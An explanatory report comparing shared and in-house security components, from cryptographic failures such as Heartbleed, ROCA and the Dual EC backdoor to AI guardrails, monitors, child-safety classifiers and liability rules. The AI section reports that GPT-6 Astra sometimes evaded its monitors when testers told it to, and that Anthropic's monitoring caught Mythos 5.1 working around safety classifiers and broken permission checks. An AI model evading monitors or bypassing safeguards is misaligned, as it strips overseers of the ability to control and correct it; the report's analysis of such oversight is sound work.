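CVE counts can't show whether shared or in-house cryptography is safer, because private code rarely gets an entry. A bank's own encryption can stay broken for decades without appearing in the catalogue if nobody outside the bank examines it. Even among public libraries, a low count may mean few flaws or few people looking for them. OpenSSL had 153 entries in the data collected by Blessing and colleagues, while BoringSSL, a version of OpenSSL that Google maintains for its own needs, had one. Google probably made BoringSSL safer by removing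 a lot of old code, but not 153 times safer.

Outsiders can sometimes test hidden code by observing what it does. *DROIDCCT* (2026) describes tests of Android Keystore, the part of Android that protects cryptographic keys. Its implementations are typically proprietary, and outsiders do not review them. The researchers collected trillions of test results, used them to identify failures and weaknesses, and reported these to the major makers of Android chips. Testers could examine a hosted guardrail similarly by sending it many inputs and studying its verdicts.

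The difference between the two app stores is also hard to interpret. Google Play requires developers to disclose whether they encrypt data in transit, but CyberInsider reports that Chinese stores do not. Wang attributes the weak encryption in Chinese apps partly to political and regulatory separation from other countries. Uren (2025), in *Chinese Mobile App Encryption is Suspiciously Awful*, suggests other possible reasons, including distrust of foreign standards, a preference for home-made designs and government encouragement of insecure practices. He notes that the WireWatch paper does not identify which of these is right.

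RedNote allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because the same company offers the app in both stores. The Google Play version did not have the flaw that exposed users' files. But it sent details of the user's phone without TLS, while the Mi Store version used TLS but did not check certificates. Google Play's rules may have helped prevent the file flaw, but they did not prevent the missing TLS.

The numbers also depend on what counts as home-made. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2022) found custom encryption in 2,887 of 12,598 apps, or 22.9 percent. Wang and colleagues found it in only 3.5 percent of apps on Google Play, partly because the 2022 count includes files stored on the phone as well as network traffic.

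### What survives these objections

Researchers tried to read data protected by popular home-made encryption protocols and succeeded with eight families out of nine. This evidence against home-made encryption does not depend on CVE counts, misuse detectors or the difference between the stores. The sample is small and was not meant to be random, and some of the hundreds of unexamined protocols may be sound. But these were the most widely used protocols, several came from companies that could afford good cryptographers, and many had basic mistakes such as fixed keys. A smaller company has little reason to think its own design would do better.

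Many alarms about misuse are harmless, so the evidence of misuse is weaker than the headline figures make it look. But attackers can exploit enough of the real mistakes that adopting a sound library is clearly not sufficient. Defaults and the packages that call the library deserve as much attention as the library itself, because one bad choice there affected thousands of apps.

These datasets don't show whether flaws inside libraries do more harm overall than misuse, because none of them records how many people each flaw exposed or how often attackers used it. A hospital can correct its own misuse of a library the same day, but it usually has to wait for the maintainers to fix a flaw in the library itself.

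## How AI companies divide shared and in-house safeguards today

A hospital that builds its chatbot on a leading AI company's model usually gets some safeguards with it, because the AI company runs its own checks on what customers send. The largest AI companies build most of these safeguards themselves and keep them private. They share a smaller set of tools, and the most developed of these deal with child abuse images, which nearly every company wants to stop.

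### What the largest developers build for themselves

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of protection against the model's use in attacks. OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests and put classifiers around it, including activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI also searches for abuse afterwards and acts against the people responsible. If an account looks risky, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitors take in more context.

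Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Out of 1,000 such requests, 85 would reach the outer layers of safeguards instead of 410, though those 85 are probably the hardest to catch.

Other monitors watch the model instead of the user. They check Astra's written reasoning and actions, and automatically stop a task that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a program is calling the model directly, the task ends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors every request in which Astra uses tools for outside users, which takes significant computing power. It also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to try.

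Anthropic uses its classifiers to separate two products, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It says they are the same underlying model, but only Fable 5 is for general use. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Anthropic also monitors its models when its own staff use them. In September 2026 it reported that this monitoring had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses.

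Google has described similar layers for Gemini in Gmail and Docs. Its own classifiers look for hidden instructions in emails and files, other software removes suspicious links, and users must confirm some risky actions. For ChatGPT's image generator, OpenAI checks the written request, any picture the user supplies, and the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a newer version that keeps the same foundations and adds some safeguards.

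Some of these components would be useless to anyone else. An activation classifier learns patterns in one model's internal numbers, which mean something different in another model. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning needs the full text, which OpenAI does not normally give to customers. Other components would work elsewhere but are risky to publish. Anyone with a copy of a classifier for biological weapons could test ways to evade it unobserved and learn from its verdicts which questions experts consider dangerous. Fable's check for distillation protects Anthropic's business as well as the public, so competitors have little reason to want it.

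OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that reads a deployer's policy and is closely related to one of OpenAI's in-house components. *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, from the non-profit ROOST, presents the model as a core part of OpenAI's own safety system. But OpenAI tested the public models alongside a separate internal one, the Safety Reasoner, so someone who practises on the public weights is not working with exactly the model that OpenAI uses.

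### When a developer's own filter reaches every customer

A filter that Anthropic builds in-house is a shared component for its customers, because every deployer that uses Fable 5 gets the same classifiers, including their errors. When the biology classifier flagged a question, the system could fall back to a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic retuned the classifier and reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company expected the biggest improvement on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or what might be causing a symptom.

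Hospital chatbots are built to answer those questions. A hospital that built on Fable 5 in June may have given patients weaker answers for two months, and its own staff could not have corrected the classifier. One update then helped every customer. The 85 percent figure counts fallbacks, so it does not show whether the retuned classifier also misses dangerous questions more often.

A hospital can add its own filter to a language model, but the developer's filter stays in place. Two hospitals that buy the same language model therefore share some safeguards, even if their guard models are completely different.

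### A free classifier for child abuse images

Fingerprint matching finds only known images of child abuse, so a company needs a classifier to find new ones. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, describe two ways to build one. Developers can train it on confirmed abuse images or combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age. The second method doesn't require illegal images, but it can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or there is no explicit nudity. Since possessing abuse images is a crime in most countries, few companies could train the better kind of classifier in-house.

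In September 2025 OpenAI was using shared tools from Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, to detect child sexual abuse material. It checked uploads against Thorn's fingerprint library and used Thorn's classifier to look for new material. In November 2026 it announced its own classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material, helped to train and test the classifier.

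Organisations must apply to use OpenAI's image classifier for child abuse material, which is free for approved applicants. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. A deployer sends an image to OpenAI and gets back one signal for whether it may show abuse and another for whether the abuse material may be AI-generated. The deployer chooses a threshold and decides what to do next. The check needs a separate request because the classifier does not work with the option that returns safety scores along with a chatbot's reply.

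OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 200. The share of correct flags would rise from 20 to 38 percent, and reviewers would have to look at 320 harmless images instead of 800. However, the comparison does not show how many abusive images both tools missed.

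Three companies tested the classifier early, and each reported something different:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video models | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | How often a strong alarm is real on fal's traffic |
| invideo AI, which makes video software | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted on an alarm |
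| SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | The classifier found 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | The share of one kind of material that it catches |

These figures cannot be combined into one error rate. The first depends on fal's threshold and on how much abuse material people send there.

OpenAI (2026) published a model card for the classifier, a document that describes how it was built and how well it works. ROOST calls it the first model card for any classifier of this kind. The card reports weaker results for images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups, and OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights the largest gap. The main signal caught about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children,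 compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children about 2.5 to 4 times as often.

If every platform used this classifier, abuse images of the same children would be more likely to get through on all of them. Bommasani and colleagues described this kind of systemic failure. Other classifiers may have the same gap or a worse one, but their developers publish no comparable figures. Rodriguez and colleagues, some of whom work with ROOST, praise OpenAI for disclosing the problem and expect the company to show improvement. A platform that knows about the gap can lower its threshold and pay for more human review, or add a classifier trained on other images.

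François and colleagues propose a way to compare these tools without giving anyone the images. A trusted body such as NCMEC would keep a test set on a secure server, run each developer's classifier on it and return the results by type of image and group of children. In its model card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests, and ROOST has begun researching how accurate existing tools are.

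### Other tools that companies share

A classifier is of little use to a small company that has nobody to review what it flags and no system for reporting it. ROOST offers a free program called Coop, which companies run on their own computers. It queues flagged items for reviewers, applies the company's rules, handles appeals and sends reports to NCMEC. It works with fingerprint matching, Google's classifier for abuse images and now OpenAI's. Coop also has a place for each outside tool's model card, and reviewers see empty fields if the developer has published nothing.

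ROOST argues for open tools much as cryptographers argue for open ciphers, saying that outsiders can study them and that closed systems concentrate risk. ROOST also points out that nobody can withdraw gpt-oss-safeguard. This protects deployers if a supplier shuts down or changes its terms, but it also prevents anyone from recalling a flawed version.

Fingerprint lists are already widely shared. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with more than 200 members, has a list of more than 2.7 million fingerprints, which it has made available to the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends the IWF and NCMEC lists, along with matching software from Microsoft, Meta, Thorn and YouTube.

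For broader harms, many deployers can use hosted filters. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell them through their cloud services, and OpenAI offers one free, which fal uses on its platform. OpenAI can return the filter's scores in the same response as a model's answer, without a separate request. But the filter doesn't stop the model from writing the answer, so the deployer's own code has to decide whether to show it. If the answer appears word by word, the scores arrive only after the last word, when the user may already have read everything. If the check fails, the response contains an error instead of scores, and poorly written code may treat the answer as safe. OpenAI also warns that deployers who set rules based on the scores may need to recalibrate them when it upgrades the filter.

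Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is meant to make such components easier to exchange. It gives many guard models and hosted filters the same set of commands, so a programmer can switch between them by changing a few lines of code. A hospital could use it to run several filters on the same test messages or to replace one quickly after someone finds a way past it. However, scores from different models are not directly comparable. A threshold of 0.5 may be strict for one model and loose for another, so the hospital has to choose the threshold again after each switch.

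Companies' filters also differ in the categories they cover. MLCommons' list of hazards, which Meta adapted for Llama Guard, includes specialised advice, privacy and defamation. OpenAI's filter has 13 categories, none of which covers these. A hospital that switched from Meta's default categories to OpenAI's would go from a filter that may block ordinary medical advice to one that does not check for it. MLCommons has given developers a common test, but companies have not adopted the same list of categories for their filters.

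Governments can supply knowledge that no company has. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and it was 96 percent accurate in early tests. Almost no real conversations are about building a bomb, so a filter that flagged nothing would be more than 96 percent accurate on them. Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. Other developers could then train their own classifiers on the same expert knowledge. That would reduce gaps in each company's understanding, but it could also give all the classifiers the same blind spots.

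### Plans for common standards

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had started before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

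The model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. But a government agency oversees FINRA, and firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three AI companies planned to launch the body without government oversight, and hoped to do so by early 2027. Unless a law or a large customer requires membership, a developer that dislikes the tests could stay out.

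Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web, it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

| Initiative | What companies would have in common |
|---|---|
| Planned standards body | Tests of the most powerful models before release |
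| Frontier Model Forum | Information about attacks and safety methods |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", and alerts about serious incidents |
| MLCommons | A list of hazards and a safety test |
| ROOST | Open software and models that deployers can install |

Most of these efforts concern tests and information, and only ROOST distributes components that a hospital could install. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. A rating could show whether a newly found attack works on one question or nearly all of them, which a report that only says a jailbreak exists does not.

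### Smaller competitors and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting those companies decide the rules and who takes part in writing them.

Common rules can favour large firms even if nobody intends it. A required test that costs $2 million would take 0.02 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 20 percent at one with $10 million. The founding companies could also choose tests that suit their own systems, such as one requiring a monitor that only they can afford to run. However, a test limited to the most powerful models would not apply to most small companies, and a small developer with a safe model could use a respected test to prove that it is safe.

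Free components can reduce large companies' advantage. ROOST argues that stricter rules without better tools could leave only established companies able to comply. A small image site could use Coop and OpenAI's classifier to meet a reporting duty that would otherwise require its own safety team. The site would then depend on a larger company, OpenAI, which supplies the classifier and decides which applicants to approve.

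Competition law also limits what rivals may agree on. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

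Lehane's position is easier to defend for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak does not raise prices or keep anyone out of the market. Agreeing to delay new models or to buy only one vendor's filter could do both, and American courts treat agreements between rivals to limit output or shut out a competitor much more severely than sharing safety information. Publishing a test that any company can use, and letting each one build its own guardrails to pass it, carries less legal risk.

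### How concentrated the use of guardrails is

The best evidence on concentration comes from child safety. François and colleagues call Microsoft's PhotoDNA the dominant tool for finding known abuse images. In April 2026 they counted fewer than five commercially available classifiers for detecting new abuse images. Thorn's and Google's made up the overwhelming majority of the outside classifiers platforms had disclosed using. OpenAI's release added a competitor to this very small market. It may add less diversity than one would expect from the number of products, because developers depend on a few organisations for confirmed images to train on.

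Public data are too limited to estimate what share of guardrails in general are shared components rather than built in-house. Providers of hosted filters rarely publish how many messages they check, and deployers seldom disclose which filter they use. Download counts for open models are a poor substitute, since one company may download the same model a thousand times in automated tests while another downloads it once and runs it on a million messages a day.

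The model of a hundred deployers could give an estimate of risk if each product's share of deployers were known. Under the square rule, with products that fail independently and each miss 3 percent of attacks, expected harm is about 9 + 291 × Σ*s*², where *s* is each product's share. Suppose one product has half the market, another has a fifth, and eight small ones divide the rest equally. Σ*s*² is then about 0.30, and expected harm with these ten products is about 97, only slightly better than the 106 for three products with equal shares.

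### Who is responsible when a bought component fails

Under the EU's AI Act, a company keeps its legal duties even if it buys a guardrail from a supplier. The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Organisations that use the system have fewer duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks.

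The strictest rules for finished systems apply to those the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that triage patients in emergency care, so a chatbot that decides who needs an ambulance could be one. If the hospital builds the chatbot and runs it under its own name, the hospital is the provider and must make sure the whole system is accurate and robust, whoever made the guard model inside. If the hospital buys a finished chatbot, the vendor is the provider, but the hospital must still follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. The hospital can become the provider by substantially changing the product. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which would then apply to this kind of system by December 2027 at the latest.

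A provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers, who must give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Act exempts suppliers that publish free and open-source tools, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. A provider that downloads a free filter may therefore be unable to demand test results from the supplier, and would then have to test the filter itself.

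The Act provides for fines but does not settle who compensates a harmed patient. That depends partly on contracts, national law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of the finished system and, if a defective component caused the harm, against the component's manufacturer. Someone who gives away open-source software outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds the same software into its product can be liable for defects in it.

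## What happened when shared security components failed

Contracts and liability rules determine who pays after a bought component fails. The number of people affected and the time needed for a repair depend on how widely the component is used and who maintains it. Security software has a much longer record of such failures than AI guardrails do.

### Heartbleed: a missing length check

Many websites use OpenSSL for their TLS connections. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a feature called the heartbeat, which lets a browser check that a connection is still open. The browser sends a short text and states its length, and the server sends the text back. If an attacker sent four letters but gave the length as 60,000, the server returned the four letters and the next 59,996 bytes of its memory. Those bytes could include passwords, other people's messages or the server's private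 key. The attacker could repeat the request indefinitely without leaving a trace in ordinary server logs.

The developers had left out one check, and the corrected code adds it by discarding any heartbeat message whose stated text length plus 19 exceeds the number of bytes received. The 19 bytes are the 3-byte header and the minimum 16 bytes of padding. Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the mistake about two years after the release. OpenSSL announced the flaw and published the fix on 7 April 2014.

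Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that 24 to 55 percent of popular HTTPS sites were initially vulnerable. By the time their regular scans began, two days after the announcement, the figure had fallen to 11 percent. Patching slowed after about two weeks, and 3 percent of the sites were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement. Vulnerable sites also needed new private keys and certificates, because an attacker might have copied the old keys before the software was patched. Only about a tenth of these sites replaced their certificates within a month, and 14 percent of those that did kept the same key.

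Heartbleed's victims seem to have included Community Health Systems, an American hospital chain that lost data on 4.5 million patients. The security firm TrustedSec reported that attackers used the bug to get into the company's network. Servers running an older version of OpenSSL, or Microsoft's library, were not exposed to it.

Companies with billions in revenue relied on OpenSSL, but the foundation behind it received about $2,000 a year in donations. After Heartbleed, large technology companies pledged several million dollars for OpenSSL and similar projects.

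### ROCA: one way of making keys

The German chip maker Infineon wrote a library that generates RSA keys inside smart cards and security chips. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes has the private key. The primes should be as close to random as possible. Infineon's library, probably to save time on slow chips, produced only primes of the form

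*p* = *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of the first few dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 and so on) and only *k* and *a* are random. A 256-bit prime made this way has just 99 bits of randomness.

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed how to exploit this. The attacker guesses part of the information about *a*, and a known mathematical method then finds *k* if the guess is right. Breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost at most about $80 of rented computing, and a 2,048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000. The weakness can also be detected from the public key. Each prime equals a power of 65537 modulo *M*, so their product does too. A quick test for this property identifies the affected keys, which let owners check their own keys but also let attackers choose targets.

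The library had been in use since at least 2012. The researchers told Infineon about the ROCA flaw in February 2017 and published it in October. Many people shared the library, but few could examine it because Infineon had kept the code secret. Evaluators had still certified products that contained it. The researchers found the flaw by studying keys the chips produced, much as outsiders tested Android Keystore by observing its behaviour.

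Laptops, security tokens and national identity cards used Infineon's chips. The best-known case is Estonia, where people use their cards to sign contracts, log in to their banks and vote. The flaw affected about 750,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. The researchers warned the Estonian authorities at the end of August 2017. The government closed its public database of keys, prepared an update, and suspended the old certificates in early November. Most holders could install the update at home because the chips could also use elliptic-curve keys, which a different part of the software generated. Without that option, the country would have had to replace the physical cards.

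Every card had the weakness, but an attacker had to break each key separately, at $20,000 each. Breaking all 750,000 keys would have cost $15 billion, but an attacker who only wanted to sign documents as one minister could have afforded to break one. With Heartbleed, by contrast, attacking each additional server cost almost nothing.

### Dual EC DRBG: a suspect standard

Encryption needs random numbers, and a generator makes many of them from a short random input. In June 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual EC DRBG, a generator from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of the result as output, and it multiplies *P* by *s* to get its next secret number. Anyone can do these multiplications, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from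 the result.

However, whoever chose the points could have picked them so that *P* = *dQ* for some number *d* that only they knew. Then

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

and multiplying an output by *d* gives the generator's next secret number. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has up to 65,536 possibilities to try, which takes a computer very little time. From then on he can predict every number the generator makes, including encryption keys.

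Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this at a conference in August 2007, 14 months after NIST published the standard. They did not accuse anyone, since nobody outside the NSA could tell whether it knew *d*. NIST kept the generator in the standard. The generator was slow and few programmers would have chosen it, but RSA Security had made it the default in its widely used BSAFE library. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

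Outsiders found the weakness in little more than a year. NIST advised against the generator six years later, in September 2013, after newspapers reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. It removed the generator from the final standard in 2015. The episode is evidence that open review is not enough, because reviewers had found the problem and NIST did not act on it.

OpenSSL had also included the generator in a version for government customers, but a bug stopped it from working at all. The code still passed its official tests, and nobody reported the bug until late 2013, presumably because nobody was using the generator. Programmers had used the bad standard where it was the default, but had not chosen it themselves.

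Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, tried to use Dual EC safely. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) found that Juniper had replaced NIST's *Q* with its own and meant to pass the output through a second random number generator, but a programming mistake caused the software to skip that step. In 2012 intruders replaced Juniper's *Q* with their own, which would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper announced the change in December 2015. Its in-house precautions had depended on a few lines of code that nobody outside the company was checking.

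### CrowdStrike: a faulty update

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. Its program on each machine runs deep inside Windows, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a file that referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the list, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program had never needed to read that value. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the new file because the tool was written as if the program supplied 21 values.

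CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but the affected customers included airlines, banks and emergency services. Tully and colleagues (2025) later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could examine.

The corrected file could not reach many of the machines because they crashed whenever they started. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the bad file, often at the keyboard and sometimes with a recovery key stored on another crashed machine. If each repair took ten minutes, the total would be 1.4 million hours of work. CrowdStrike's customers were all competing for the same technicians, and such competition can make harm grow faster than the number of organisations affected. CrowdStrike said that 97 percent of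 its Windows sensors were back online after six days.

Releasing the file in stages would have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1 percent of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since added staged releases and lets customers decide when to receive such files. But a customer who waits a day for each update is also a day late in recognising new attacks.

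### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The public eventually learned how the component had failed in the four earlier cases, but it has not in the newest one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each company, during tests of models it had not yet released, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods now used online. These flaws lie in the mathematics, so they are as old as the algorithms, and correcting a few lines of code will not remove them.

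Three US agencies, including the NSA, warned on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses. He added that people whose devices update automatically would be protected without doing anything.

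The companies have not named the algorithms and are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) confirmed on 6 December that the companies will not publish their methods. *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (Latacora, 2026) shares a guess by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda that the discovery concerns common elliptic curves, which most secure websites use. If Valsorda is right, the weakness is in the same family of methods that Estonia switched to after ROCA. Neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed his guess.

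The newer US standards, which NIST designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected, but they can still have weaknesses of their own. On 30 November Anthropic had published a separate result, a quantum algorithm for attacking lattice problems of the kind behind ML-KEM, NIST's main standard for agreeing on keys. An assessment by outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), estimates that using the algorithm on even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, compared with 2^128 steps to try every 128-bit AES key. The attack's advantage grows with the size of a lattice's individual parts, while ML-KEM keeps that size fixed and becomes stronger by adding more parts. NIST (2026) assessed the result and remains confident in its standards.

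The two announcements call for different responses. On the lattice result, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organisations that already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because they could lose more by making a mistake while changing keys in a hurry. On the weaknesses in older algorithms, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) advises moving to standards such as ML-KEM sooner. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle support that advice alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, which plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

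Withholding the details gives defenders time, but outsiders then cannot judge how urgent the problem is. They have to rely on two companies and on agencies that received the information through classified channels. The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice result had asked AI companies to share more, including which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. Such a list would help defenders and would probably reveal less to attackers than a method would, but a complete list would also show, by omission, which systems had been broken.

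### Preparing to replace an algorithm

Cryptographers expect some of their algorithms to fail, as SIKE and Rainbow did, so they try to make them replaceable, which is called cryptographic agility. When a browser opens a TLS connection, it sends a list of the methods it supports, and the server picks one. Browser makers and website operators can therefore add a new method before everyone else is ready for it, and later drop the old one. A program that stores encrypted files can label each one with the algorithm that encrypted it. The program can then use the label to choose the right algorithm for opening an old file, and the owner can use it to find files that need encrypting again.

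Being able to swap algorithms also creates a risk. In 2015 Adrian and colleagues described Logjam, an attack in which someone on the network made a browser and server fall back to weak keys left over from American export rules of the 1990s. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Being able to swap algorithms therefore only works if somebody removes the old options. It also can't protect messages an attacker has already recorded, because he can read them once he is able to break the old method.

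A hybrid key exchange avoids relying on a single algorithm. The two computers agree on one key with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then combine them into the key they use. An attacker has to break both methods to get it. Browsers already do this on many connections, and Whitehouse said about 70 percent of British internet traffic has post-quantum protection. If Latacora's guess is right, ML-KEM still protects the contents of hybrid connections, but not the elliptic-curve signatures that prove a server's identity.

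In March 2025 NIST also selected HQC, over BIKE, as a backup for ML-KEM. ML-KEM relies on structured lattices, while HQC relies on error-correcting codes, which engineers have long used to repair damaged data, so a breakthrough against lattices would probably leave HQC secure. HQC needs more computing resources than ML-KEM, and NIST still recommends ML-KEM for general use.

But HQC is not ready. NIST expected to publish a draft about a year after choosing HQC and the final standard in 2027, but the news list on its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page, updated in late October 2026, shows no draft. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026), a NIST report from the same month lists HQC as under development and mentions no plans for another key-agreement backup. Organisations are therefore moving quickly to ML-KEM without a finished alternative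 among NIST's post-quantum standards.

Digital signatures already have a backup standard, SLH-DSA, which was adopted in 2024 and relies on hash functions instead of lattices. Its signatures take 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA, the main lattice-based standard. The larger signatures are a burden for small devices that check many of them, and most organisations will probably accept the risk of relying on lattices to avoid it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group still wants NIST to standardise more designs based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

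### Reach and repair compared

| Case | Time until someone found the weakness | Central repair | Repair by everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | About two years after release | A fix on the day of the announcement | 3% of popular HTTPS sites still vulnerable after almost two months |
| ROCA | At least five years | About nine months from the first report to Estonia's update | Estonians could update their cards until March 2018 |
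| Dual EC DRBG | 14 months after NIST's standard | Six more years until NIST advised against it | Juniper's customers exposed until December 2015 |
| CrowdStrike | Minutes | File withdrawn after 78 minutes | 97% of sensors back online after six days |
| December 2026 | Not public | Replacement standards ready since 2024 | Mid-2027 for Anthropic and OpenAI; end of 2030 for Britain's highest-priority systems |

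Sharing made each of these failures more widespread. The missing length check in OpenSSL exposed a large part of the web, whereas the same mistake in one company's private server software would have exposed only that company's customers. But a single fix to OpenSSL could serve all the affected sites.

Sharing also let researchers look for everyone affected by a flaw with a single test, whereas in-house software would have required a new test for every company. One program could check any server for Heartbleed, and another could check any public key for ROCA. When Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of servers vulnerable to Heartbleed, those operators were nearly 50 percent more likely to patch than a comparison group that had not yet been warned.

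The slow part of a fix was usually the work each user had to do. Automatic updates would have closed Heartbleed much faster, but an automatic update caused the CrowdStrike outage. Staged releases are a reasonable compromise, including for shared guardrails. For example, a hospital could apply a new filter to a tenth of its conversations for a day before using it on the rest. A fix for an attack already in progress may need to go out faster.

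A shared component that can be repaired in one place can also fail there for everyone who uses it. NIST could have withdrawn Dual EC in 2007, and users of the BSAFE default depended on NIST or RSA to act. The NSA, if it knew *d*, needed to influence only one standard and one library to reach thousands of products. This is harder to do when designers publish the reasons for their choices, and when users are free to choose another component. Programmers who could choose another generator could avoid Dual EC without having to prove that anyone had tampered with it.

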